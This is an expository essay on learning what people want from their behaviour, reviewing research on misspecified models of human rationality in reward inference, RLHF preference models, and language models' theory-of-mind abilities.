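They proved that two reward functions are equivalent in the stricter sense exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The simplest is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose the café opens on half of evenings, at random, and the woman can't find out whether it is open before she sets out. If finding it open is worth 10 to her and finding it closed is worth 0, a walk there is worth 5 on average. If the two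 values are swapped, the average is still 5, and she will make the same walks.

The remaining change, *potential shaping*, gives her points when she arrives somewhere and takes back more when she leaves. If the extra amount exactly offsets her discounting of the future, the gain and loss cancel out and her behaviour doesn't change.

Skalse and Abate measure errors of degree by the distance between two reward functions, which is 0 if they order all policies identically and 1 if they order them in reverse. A small distance guarantees that acting on the wrong reward function causes little regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, while a large distance guarantees that large regret is possible.

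### Errors that do no harm

Suppose a learner assumes one rule linking rewards to behaviour, while the person follows another. Skalse and Abate call the assumed rule *robust* to this error if the learner always learns a reward function equivalent to the true one. (They add some technical conditions, such as that the learner would have succeeded if its rule had been right.) They proved that the rule is robust only if the person behaves exactly as it would predict for some reward function equivalent to the true one.

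A learner with the wrong value of β, the number that sets how reliably people pick the better option, passes this test. Halving β changes behaviour in the same way as halving every reward, so the learner still puts all policies in the right order. A wrong β is also the only error that the noisily rational model is robust to in the stricter sense.

The model of how the person chooses can be much less accurate if the learner only has to find the best policy. The person can then follow any rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best action the most likely one in each situation. Their mistakes can follow a pattern. But this doesn't cover someone who wants to quit smoking and still smokes on nine days out of ten, because their most common choice isn't the best one.

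Strict optimality tolerates no error at all.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

None of the standard models is robust to an incorrect discount factor, γ, or to incorrect assumptions about the outcomes of actions. A small example shows how an incorrect discount factor can cause problems.

Suppose a woman can get soup downstairs immediately or walk 30 minutes for noodles. Soup is worth 2 to her, noodles 1.75 and staying at home 0. Her discount factor γ is 0.99 per minute, so the noodles are worth 1.75 × 0.99³⁰, or 1.29, when she is deciding whether to go. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she chooses soup over staying at home on 88% of evenings, and noodles over staying at home on 78%.

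A learner that has the correct β but assumes that γ is 0.98 will estimate the value of soup correctly, because soup involves no delay. From the 78%, it will also correctly infer that the noodles are worth 1.29 before the walk. But it will divide this by 0.98³⁰, which is 0.55, and estimate that noodles are worth 2.37. It will therefore rank noodles above soup, even though she prefers soup.

The learner still predicts these choices perfectly. The mistake matters when a helper can deliver either meal to her door, because the helper will wrongly bring noodles. Moving the noodle shop closer would expose the error, provided she likes the noodles just as much after a shorter walk. The error grows with longer delays, and at 100 minutes the learner would overstate the value of the noodles almost threefold. Abbring and Daljord noted that economists usually just choose a discount factor.

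Skalse and Abate proved a more extreme result, that the inferred reward function can be at least half the maximum distance from the truth however close the assumed γ is to the true one. To see why, suppose the woman's reward function includes a kind of loan, which gives her 990 points when she enters the café and takes away 1,000 when she leaves a minute later. If her true γ is 0.99, the later loss is worth −990 when she arrives, so the loan makes no difference to her. If a machine assumes 0.98, the loss is worth only −980, and every visit seems to bring a gain of 10. We can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward function includes the loan, but the machine would give the loan more weight than the noodles.

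A learner that expected people to have ordinary wants would not attribute such a loan to her. Skalse and Abate say that their analysis stays largely the same when they add assumptions about which reward functions are likely, though they call some of these results preliminary. The soup example contains no loan, so ruling out absurd reward functions limits the damage but does not eliminate it.

Skalse and Abate also found that no continuous model, including noisy rationality, is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the behaviour itself. For example, someone who goes out on 50.1% of evenings seems to prefer going out, but a shift of 0.2 percentage points would reverse that conclusion. This result is less worrying because the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, and Skalse and Abate accept that such people are unlikely.

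### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan were more hopeful in *On the sensitivity of reward inference to misspecified human models* (2023). They found that small biases chosen by an adversary can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but they also found conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Many of their results require *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that the fit to the data worsens quickly enough as the inferred reward moves away from its best value.

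A single choice illustrates how both findings can be true. In the noisily rational model with β at 1, a learner that sees someone go out on 51% of evenings instead of 50% changes its estimate of the difference in value by only 0.04. If the figure is 99.9% instead of 99%, the estimate jumps from 4.6 to 6.9, and it grows without limit as the figure approaches 100%. For a small error in the probability p,

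error in value ≈ error in p / (p·(1 − p))

When the learner's assumptions are slightly wrong, the error in the inferred preferences stays proportionately small if the learner relies on choices that could easily have gone either way. The error can be enormous if it relies on choices that people almost always make the same way, because slightly misunderstanding their rare lapses then greatly changes the inferred preferences.

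Skalse and Abate object that Hong and her co-authors compare raw scores, which treats 0.01 and −0.01 as nearly the same. They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best, because loans and similar changes usually leave many that fit equally well. They add that the earlier paper doesn't establish whether strong log-concavity holds in ordinary circumstances. These are fair objections to a general guarantee, but the bound is still useful where researchers can pick the questions, because they can ask about options that people find hard to choose between.

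### Biases as changes to a planning rule

Worst cases don't tell us how much a typical error matters. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, investigated that with simulated people. They started from the *Bellman update*, a standard calculation for planning ahead:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·[r + γ·V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action a, the planner adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of each possible next situation s′, then sums these totals weighted by their probabilities P. It sets V(s) to the value of the best action. It can start with every value at zero and repeat the update until the values stop changing. Each repetition accounts for one more future step.

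Someone who did this correctly would plan perfectly. Chan and colleagues created biases by changing one part of the update at a time.

| Part changed | What the simulated person does | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action (max) | Favours better actions without always choosing the best | Noisy choice |
| Probabilities (P) | Exaggerates how likely the likeliest outcome is | Illusion of control |
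| Probabilities (P) | Gives extra weight to good outcomes, or to bad ones | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward (r) | Counts losses differently from gains | Loss aversion |
| Adding present and future | Cares about the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting (γ) | Discounts too steeply, or looks only a few steps ahead | Short-sightedness |

They could also set the strength of each bias. For the illusion of control, they raised each probability to a power n and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If a move works 80% of the time and n is 2, the person acts as if it worked 94% of the time. They included hyperbolic discounting too. The list organises planning errors neatly, but it leaves a lot out. It includes only one of the five biases Armstrong used to show how varied biases are, the illusion of control.

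In the main experiment, each simulated person moved between ten situations, with two actions available in each. After watching up to 30 steps, the learner calculated the exact probability of each of 64 possible reward functions. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one, so lower was better. This measure penalises confident mistakes. If there were only two candidates, a learner that gave each 50% would score 0.69, while one that gave the true one only 1% would score 4.6.

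When the learner wrongly assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. In one example, a short-sighted walker on a small grid heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for the walker to consider. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one.

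But in many cases, a learner given the right type of bias and the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness helped, as when the learner treated someone who discounted too steeply as someone who looked a fixed number of steps ahead. This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic scenario, since knowing that a person is short-sighted could be valuable even without knowing how short-sighted they are.

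Chan and colleagues' result is compatible with the theorem about discount factors because they gave their learner a short list of sensible reward functions, none of which included a loan of 990 points, and measured average performance. A rough model of people's errors may therefore be good enough if something else has already narrowed down what those people might want.

### What mistakes can reveal

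Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one if the learner models the bias correctly. A perfectly rational person who likes the café better than home goes there every evening, whether the difference is 1 unit or 2. A noisily rational person with β at 1 goes on 73% of evenings if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 2, so the frequency of mistakes reveals how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments noisy choices reveal the reward function completely, while rational choices reveal nothing about it.

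The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward function was. The learner scored 1.383 (lower is better), almost the same as the 1.386 it would have scored by giving each reward function an equal chance. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged in most cases, but went off the road to overtake when the reward function put enough weight on speed. That difference lowered the learner's score to 0.690.

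In the main experiment, every type of bias except loss aversion had some strength at which it revealed more about preferences than perfect rationality did, though many other strengths made inference harder. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that using this extra information requires a precise model of the bias. We can conclude that the difficulty in inferring what people want comes from not knowing how they are irrational, rather than from irrationality itself.

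### How people judge two clips

Much of the human feedback used to train AI consists of comparisons. People say which of two examples of a system's behaviour is better, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would make those judgements likely. The algorithm therefore needs a model of how people judge.

Most researchers assume that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the higher total, known as the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the decisions instead, by how much value each one gives up:

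regret of a clip = Σ [V\*(s) − Q(s, a)]

V\*(s) is the value of acting as well as possible from situation s, and Q(s, a), as in the formula for noisy rationality, is the value of taking action a first. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall but not yet hitting it, and another might show a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, because only the scrape is penalised within the clips, but the second has less regret.

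Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited judgements based on regret identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, whereas judgements based on partial return may not. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. People who judge by partial return, adding up the rewards in each clip without error, will rank the win above the safe choice and the safe choice above the loss with either prize, so their rankings don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. People who judge by regret will approve of the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where the agent loses, and disapprove when the prize is 9.

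Another failure occurs in tasks that can end early. An agent that loses a point for every step will hurry to its goal, while one that gains a point for every step may avoid the goal forever. Switching between these rewards changes the totals of any two clips of equal length by the same amount, so judgements based on partial return stay the same. If people judge by partial return, it is also impossible to infer the discount factor from single-step clips, which Knox and colleagues say are standard in the best-known work on language models.

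To find out how people judge in practice, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game in which reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and moving usually cost a dollar or two, so the researchers knew the reward function. After excluding people who seemed not to have understood the game, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The regret model predicted these judgements better than the partial return model, but neither came close to accounting for them fully. The regret model's average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for tossing a coin, which means it gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, against 54% and 50%.

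Even so, both models led to nearly optimal driving when they learned from about 180 or more judgements. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. This supports the optimists, because a rather poor model of human judgement was good enough to learn what to do. But the partial return model relied on a second batch of judgements, which Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to improve its performance. Without that batch, it did worse than driving at random, a failure they could detect easily because they knew the true rewards.

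### What labellers expect of the machine

When a person compares two clips, their judgement may reflect both what they want and what they believe the machine will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car learns to take that road but drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

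Dandekar and colleagues put a limit on the damage. Suppose a labeller misjudges the long-term value of one action in one situation by an amount d. Compared with the best policy that the same comparisons could have produced, the loss is at most

d / (1 − γ)

The proof assumes that labellers make no random errors, that they compare single steps, and that the machine obeys every judgement. Under those conditions the harm stays in proportion to the mistake, as the optimists' argument requires, but the multiplier can be large. With γ at 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 point can lead to a loss of up to 10 points, and with γ at 0.99 the loss can reach 100.

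The next experiment used a simulated agent that had to reach a goal on a grid without falling off a cliff. The agent made some of its moves at random, and the simulated labeller could be wrong about how many. When the agent made no random moves, a labeller who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, while one who thought 10% of the moves were random produced 3.49. When half the moves were random, a labeller who knew this produced −7.36, and one who thought none were random produced −8.45.

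However, the correct belief about the agent didn't always give the best result. When 10% of the agent's moves were random, labellers who thought it was faultless produced a return of 3.11, while those who knew the truth produced 1.47. A small mistake about the agent could therefore reduce the return by more than half in one case and increase it in another.

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs affect real people's judgements. They showed one group a video of a self-driving car behaving well, another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster and one more cautious clip in each pair. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the final analysis used 46 from each group. People who had seen the bad driving favoured caution more than those who had seen the good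 driving when only extremely confident answers were counted (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

Dandekar and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so the groups presumably wanted much the same things from a car. A learner that ignored beliefs would conclude that those who saw the crashes cared more about safety. This is a real example of labels mixing beliefs with preferences, as pessimists would expect. But a short video was enough to shift the judgements in a predictable direction, which suggests a remedy. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the machine's limitations and regularly showing them how it currently behaves.

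### Changing how people answer

Researchers can try to get people to follow the assumed preference model instead of changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to judge clips by a particular rule, such as partial return or regret. They showed some people the relevant totals for each clip, trained others to apply the rule, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group.

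Showing people the totals made them follow the chosen rule closely, and so did training them. Changing the question had a weaker effect, which was statistically significant only for some rules in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, people learned a rule and then had to apply it to a new task. For one of the rules, the training had no effect on their judgements in the new task, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest the process may have been too tiring.

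If this approach worked widely, researchers would know how people's answers related to their wants without having to discover it, which is part of what optimists need. Showing people the totals can't achieve this in practice, because calculating them requires the reward function researchers are trying to learn. Training and rewording avoid this problem, but it is harder to check that they don't change people's wants when nobody has set the rewards in advance. People may also have their own reasons for answering as they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

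These methods only affect answers that people have yet to give, so they can't make records of past behaviour, such as ten years of a smoker's cigarette purchases, follow a rule that the smoker never learned.

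## Whether a machine can acquire human theory of mind

A friend who looked through those ten years of purchases might notice that they stopped every January and resumed in February, and guess that the smoker kept trying to quit. People constantly make guesses like this, and in simple cases they largely agree. Optimists hope that a machine can learn the same ability from a few labelled examples and a great deal of human writing. Language models have now trained on much of that writing, so researchers can test how much of the ability they have acquired. The standard for success depends partly on how much the ability varies between people.

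### Reading a walk past some food trucks

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them from his office. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

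From his path alone, people judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They inferred both a desire for something that never appears in the scene and a false belief about where it was.

Baker and colleagues built an inverse-planning model to reproduce these judgements. It assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs sensibly, prefers not to walk far, and is noisily rational. It also assumes that his tastes stay fixed during the walk, though his beliefs can change. The model then infers which tastes and initial beliefs would make the walk likely.

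Many combinations of preference and belief would explain the student's detour. Suppose it takes him 2 units of effort. If Mexican food is worth 4 units more to him than Korean, the detour makes sense only if he thinks the chance of finding the Mexican truck is above 50%. If it is worth 10 units more, any chance above 20% is enough. He could therefore take the same walk because he strongly prefers Mexican food but doubts the truck is there, or because he mildly prefers it and is confident the truck is there. The model initially gives all such combinations roughly equal weight, then averages over those that fit his behaviour.

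The model's answers were close to people's. Sixteen people rated 73 scenes, and their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect match. When Baker and colleagues altered the model so that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and to about zero for beliefs. A method that used only the direction of the student's movements matched people's judgements of his beliefs almost as well as the full model, but was much worse on desires, at 0.62. So people don't seem to infer what someone wants just from where he is heading.

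Some of the human ability to infer mental states appears early in childhood. Richardson, Baker and colleagues showed a short film to children aged three to six, and their results suggest that young children spontaneously infer desires or preferences from it.

The truck experiment reveals little about bias, however. Baker and colleagues made 78 scenes but left five out of the analysis because the student's path was inconsistent with rational choice. Those five would have been especially interesting here, since an observer has to attribute such a path to a mistake or to some odder motive.

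### Sharing a burrito

People also take account of things that no map of the campus would show. If two people at a food truck take bites from the same burrito, most observers would guess that they are a couple or close friends. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, extended the model to cover such cases. An action now has a cost in physical effort and a cost in discomfort, where

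discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

The risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, for example through saliva. I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy increases.

Suppose biting from the same burrito has a risk of 10, γ is 1, and fetching a knife to cut it takes 3 units of effort and causes no discomfort. For a couple with an intimacy of 0.9, biting causes 1 unit of discomfort, so they bite. For two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.2, biting causes 8 units, so they fetch the knife. An observer who sees two people share bites can therefore infer that they are close. But if the only knife is at the far end of the street and fetching it takes 9 units of effort, the colleagues will bite too, and the observer learns much less.

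People reasoned in this way. In six experiments, 1,554 participants read short stories and judged how much the characters wanted something, how close they were, or how hard it would have been to avoid the contact. The model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements at about 0.99 in each pair of experiments. A model with no term for discomfort could not explain why the relationship mattered. Using the numbers that Chen and colleagues had estimated from stories about food, the model also predicted judgements of stories about sharing a bed or confiding a secret, with a correlation of 0.98.

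This is some of the best evidence that people judge motives by a few general principles, which the optimists' case requires. A machine would then not have to learn separate rules for burritos, beds and secrets. It would still have to know which actions are risky and what else the people could have done. Chen and colleagues got that information from a language model.

### Where people disagree

A high correlation with an average doesn't mean that everyone agrees. When Chen and colleagues split their participants into two halves, the halves had almost identical averages, but that would happen even if a third of each half disagreed with the rest. Another limitation is that the food stories were set in the United States.

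In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller asked people in the United States and southern India to explain everyday actions. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *12.3 Culture*, Americans mostly attributed other people's actions to personal qualities, saying, for example, "That's just the type of person she is". Indians more often mentioned circumstances, such as "The man is unemployed".

These explanations differ in how much they attribute to preferences. The café-goer's walk across town is good evidence of what she wants if she goes because she loves noodles, but much weaker evidence of her taste in food if she goes because her aunt runs the café and expects her on Tuesdays. A machine that had learned from American explanations might therefore attribute more desires to her than one that had learned from Indian explanations.

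Psychologists call the tendency to overrate personal qualities and underrate circumstances the fundamental attribution error. This creates a conflict for a machine that is supposed to learn from both people and psychology papers, because what many Americans treat as common sense about other people is a bias according to the papers.

The same disagreement appears in written texts. *Culture and Cause* compared English-language and Chinese-language newspaper reports of the same crimes. The English reports put more emphasis on the criminal's character, while the Chinese reports put more on the situation. A language model trained on both may interpret a person differently depending on the language of the question.

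It is less clear how deep the variation goes. In *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, Lillard used anthropological and experimental reports to examine which parts of the European-American theory of mind are universal. In some cultures, people rarely explain behaviour by mental states, and in some, doing so is taboo. But someone who declines to talk about another person's thoughts may still have a view about them. Miller's participants differed over which causes to mention, but an aunt's expectations and a love of noodles can both be real causes. Her results don't suggest that Indians and Americans would disagree about whether a woman who walks to a closed café knows that it has closed.

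Disagreement about bias may be harder to resolve. People tend to see biases in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. A manager who turns down an applicant may say she used her judgement, while a colleague says she was prejudiced. Armstrong suggested that people tend to assess each other with the same mental machinery they use to assess themselves, but the blind spot implies they don't apply it evenly. Someone who collects labels for a machine must then decide whether to trust the person who acted, who knows more about her own reasons, or the person who watched, who has less to gain from excusing her.

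A machine that has acquired human theory of mind should therefore agree with people where they agree, and recognise the cases where they don't.

### What a character believes

"Theory of mind" covers several abilities, and a machine could have one without the others. It might answer questions about what a character believes, predict what people will do, or tell people's preferences from their errors. Only the last ability bears directly on whether a machine can learn what people want, but researchers have mostly tested the first two.

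In a typical false-belief task, a boy puts a toy in a cupboard and leaves, and his sister moves it to a drawer. To predict where he will look for it, one has to distinguish where the toy is from where he thinks it is.

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, built a system around GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, that scored between 92% and 95% on three sets of questions of this kind, about beliefs, goals and intentions. The system keeps a separate record for each character of what that character has seen, done and heard, and from whom. This lets it handle stories like one in which Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. Jessica was trying to help if she believed the magazine was in the cabinet, but she was probably misleading him if she believed it was on the table.

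The records helped most when something changed without a character's knowledge. In a test based on 50 stories, they raised the accuracy of answers about beliefs from 22% to 99%. The system always identified the object's real location correctly, with or without the records. Its errors about beliefs therefore came from assuming the character had the same information as the system, and a fairly simple rule about who had access to what was enough to correct this.

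A model may correctly answer questions about someone's beliefs but fail to act on that knowledge. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in 300 simulated household tasks. Several agents had to cooperate on each task, but each had private information and could send only a few messages. An agent might know that its partner couldn't see the kitchen, for example, and still forget to tell the partner that the bowl was on the table. On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed any task in all three attempts, but on average they answered 45% of the questions about their partners' knowledge correctly.

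The score of zero looks worse than it is, because Juneja and colleagues generated the new tasks, especially the harder half, largely from ones that models had already failed. On the easier half, one of the Gemini models completed 42.5% of its attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. Evidently a model can state a belief without using it, or succeed at cooperating without being able to say what its partner believes. The study dates from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

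The characters in both studies may lack information, but they aren't tempted or prejudiced. Even a perfect score would show only that a machine can recognise one of the three explanations of the café-goer's walk, namely that she hadn't heard about the closure.

### Predicting what people will do

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models' predictions with people's real choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. It used 9,831 pairs of gambles, each considered by at least 15 people. The paper treats picking the gamble with the higher average payoff as the most rational choice.

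When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated with that rule at 0.94, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated only moderately with people's choices, at 0.61. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

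The models may not have overestimated people's rationality, though. Someone who takes a certain $5 over an even chance of $12 or nothing gives up $1 on average. That may be an error, or the person may just dislike risk. If it's dislike of risk, GPT-4o was wrong about what people want but could have been right about how well they pursue it. Both explanations fit the choices, so the finding in the paper's title depends on first deciding what counts as a preference.

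In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) predict people's behaviour without modelling their wants or beliefs. They observe that people often treat each other as following a script. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing doesn't need to know where the pedestrian is going. Their system, ROTE, takes a person's moves around a grid and uses a language model to write many short programs that could produce them, such as "go left until you reach a wall, then go right". It then gives more weight to the programs that predict the moves correctly.

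If the system allows a 10% chance of a slip and there are six possible actions, a program's weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each move it predicts correctly and by 0.02 for each one it gets wrong, because the 10% is shared among the five other actions. One extra correct prediction therefore makes a program 45 times as probable relative to its rivals, and two make it about 2,000 times as probable.

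When people played the game, ROTE predicted their next move about as accurately as other people could. Over the next ten moves it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 18% for a language model that predicted moves directly and 16% for a system that inferred goals and beliefs. Random guessing would score about 17%, so the last system did no better than chance, at least with the small language models that Jha and colleagues used. Human predictors still did much better than ROTE when a player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, so these results don't show that attributing wants to people is a poor way to predict them.

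After ROTE was shown a simulated player patrolling one grid, its programs also predicted the player's behaviour in a grid with a different layout better than the rival methods did.

A program of this kind resembles the indifferent decomposition, in which the café-goer wants nothing and merely carries out her policy. "On Tuesdays, walk to the café" predicts her behaviour very well, and if she acts from habit, it may even be the most accurate description of her. But it gives a helper no reason to tell her that the café has closed. Jha and colleagues say their work concerns only the prediction of actions, though they suggest that predicting a person's internal decision-making states could amount to inferring beliefs. Their results show that a machine can predict people well without any model of what they want, so good predictions are poor evidence that it has such a model.

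### Telling preferences from errors

Liu and colleagues also tested whether language models infer preferences from choices as people do. They took the design from an earlier psychology experiment, in which people saw 47 choices between bundles of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet, X. Giving up two other sweets to get X is good evidence of liking it, while taking X when nothing else is on offer is very weak evidence. In another version, the bundles contained electric shocks, and choosing one shock over two doesn't suggest a particular liking for that shock.

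GPT-4o's ranking of the choices between sweets had a correlation of 0.97 with people's when it reasoned step by step. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, reached only 0.28 when it answered without reasoning. For choices between shocks, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.87. People's rankings of the choices between sweets had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a formula that assumes noisy rationality.

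A language model from 2024 interpreted unfamiliar choices almost exactly as people do, without being trained specifically for the task, which is encouraging for optimists. Liu and colleagues conclude, more worryingly, that models and people both mistakenly assume others are rational. If they are right, a machine that copied human theory of mind perfectly would also copy this mistake.

But the people in this experiment had no particular reason to suspect an error. Someone who reads only that a stranger chose a red sweet over a blue one has little basis for saying that the stranger was tempted or confused. When people know more, they do consider such explanations, as they did for the diner in the experiment by Evans and colleagues. So the ranking task measures how people infer preferences when they assume there are no errors, but it doesn't test whether they or the models can tell preferences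 from errors.

The same limitation applies to Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, who used newer models. They simulated customers who each divide a budget between two investments, only one of which will pay out, with equal probability. A cautious customer buys some of both. The customers differ in risk aversion, meaning how quickly extra money loses its value for them, and in disappointment aversion, meaning how much extra weight they give to the worse outcome. The weight on the better outcome is

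w = 1 / (2 + d)

where d is the disappointment aversion. A customer with d = 0 weighs both outcomes equally. One with d = 0.9 gives the better outcome a weight of 0.34 and the worse one 0.66.

GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each received up to 125 of a customer's past choices and recommended how that customer should invest at new prices. For a customer with fairly typical preferences, GPT-5's recommendations were within 5% of the best ones, on average, after five examples, and another 120 examples did not improve them. Kim and colleagues then worked out what preferences its recommendations implied. For this customer, the implied risk aversion moved towards the true figure as the examples accumulated, but the implied disappointment aversion stayed near zero, which is the standard assumption in economics. Claude learned both across most of the range of preferences. Gemini did best with customers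 who were very averse to disappointment.

Three simple statistical methods also kept improving with more examples, for nearly all types of customer. One of them, nearest neighbours, looks up what the customer did at the most similar prices and recommends something like it. This suggests that the customers' choices contained enough information and that GPT-5 failed to use it. It also suggests that making good recommendations in this test doesn't require a concept of preference.

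Repeating the customers' choices works because the customers never make mistakes. With real people, the same method would recommend cigarettes to the smoker. Kim and colleagues note that researchers could apply their framework to people with systematic biases by taking the observed choices as the standard. A system that learned to reproduce a bias would then score highly for doing so.

### Copying a bias after reading about it

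Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, came closer to testing the distinction itself. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment, they added that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices are not evidence that people liked Tenits more, because anyone who valued the currencies equally would also take the larger amount.

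The models then chose between a certain sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of either currency with equal probability. They took the certain sum more often when it was in Tenits, and swapping the currencies' names reversed the pattern. The effect was about as strong as in another experiment in which people really had favoured Tenits, choosing 11 of them over 12 Tanas. In all its answers, GPT-4o treated the uninformative choices as a sign that people preferred Tenits.

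This is a clear logical mistake, and one that would mislead a learner about what people want. However, the instructions encouraged it by saying that people "tend to treat them differently" before listing the choices. A cooperative reader might well have taken that to mean that people had a favourite.

In a further experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They then decided whether to accept coin-toss bets, such as one that would win $6 or lose $5. Without any paper, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times as much weight as gains. After it read a summary that reported strong loss aversion, the figure rose to 1.79, and with the full paper it was 1.52. After it read a summary that reported almost none, the figure was 1.04.

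Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can make language models more biased, even when the papers call the behaviour a bias. That would be a problem for Armstrong's suggestion of telling an AI to treat psychology research as roughly true. The AI is supposed to learn from the research that people overweight losses, and allow for this when it works out what they want. These models seemed to use the research as a guide for their own choices.

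The experiment doesn't establish that the models failed to understand the papers. They had instructions to answer using only the information provided, and a paper on how people choose contains little other information to base an answer on, so they may have answered as the people in the paper would have. Yechiam and Tarabeih also didn't ask them to interpret anyone's choices. A model could copy loss aversion in its own choices and still say, if asked, that a person who turned down a good bet had made a mistake. Both models date from 2024, so even a real failure might not recur in later ones.

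None of these studies tested whether a model could separate a person's real errors from their preferences, given a record of what the person did. Abels and colleagues separated errors from preferences in language models' own behaviour, but they used their own formula to do it.

### From conversation to interpretation

Models trained to predict text have evidently picked up much of the human way of talking about motives. A chatbot asked why a woman might walk to a café that has closed will probably give the same explanations as a friend would. Optimists can reasonably count this in their favour. In the pessimistic scenario, a learner already needs theory of mind to extract theory of mind from texts. For the clear cases on which people agree, this circularity seems to be less of an obstacle than it looked.

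The optimistic scenario requires more than this. A helper has to be able to use the ability by itself, on the record of a particular person, and get an answer that depends on that person. When a chatbot explains the woman's walk, it may be drawing on what novelists usually write about such women, on what the user seems to want to hear, or on how the question describes her. In conversation these influences are hard to separate and often do no harm. They matter when the answer decides what a machine will do for her. If the chatbot says "habit" when the question calls her elderly and "love of noodles" when it calls her a student, though the walks are identical, it is telling us about stereotypes. (A good human judge would use her age too, but would give it less weight after following her for a year.)

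It would be enough for this purpose if the network gave stable answers to a standard question, such as "What did she want, what did she believe, and where did she go wrong?", and changed them only when relevant facts changed. The ability need not occupy a separate part of the network. Researchers could test the stability of the answers by rewording the descriptions and altering details that shouldn't matter.

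So far, the most successful systems have isolated the ability by putting structure outside the language model. Liao and colleagues keep each character's knowledge in separate records. Chen and colleagues ask a language model what else two people could have done, and how much effort and exposure each option would have involved. They then use a formula they wrote themselves to infer what the two wanted and how close they were. The language model provides common sense about burritos and knives, while the researchers' structural assumptions separate the causes of the act. Those assumptions fit in a couple of equations, which supports the optimists' view that the human contribution can be small.

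Neither system represents bias, but it could be added. The smoker's ten years of purchases establish only that the real preference for smoking, u, and the pull of temptation add up to 2.2 units. A language model could estimate the temptation from everything people have written about cigarettes, and the conclusion would then depend on that estimate. If the estimate is 3 units, u is −0.8 and the smoker wants to quit. If it is 1 unit, u is 1.2 and the smoker wants to smoke.

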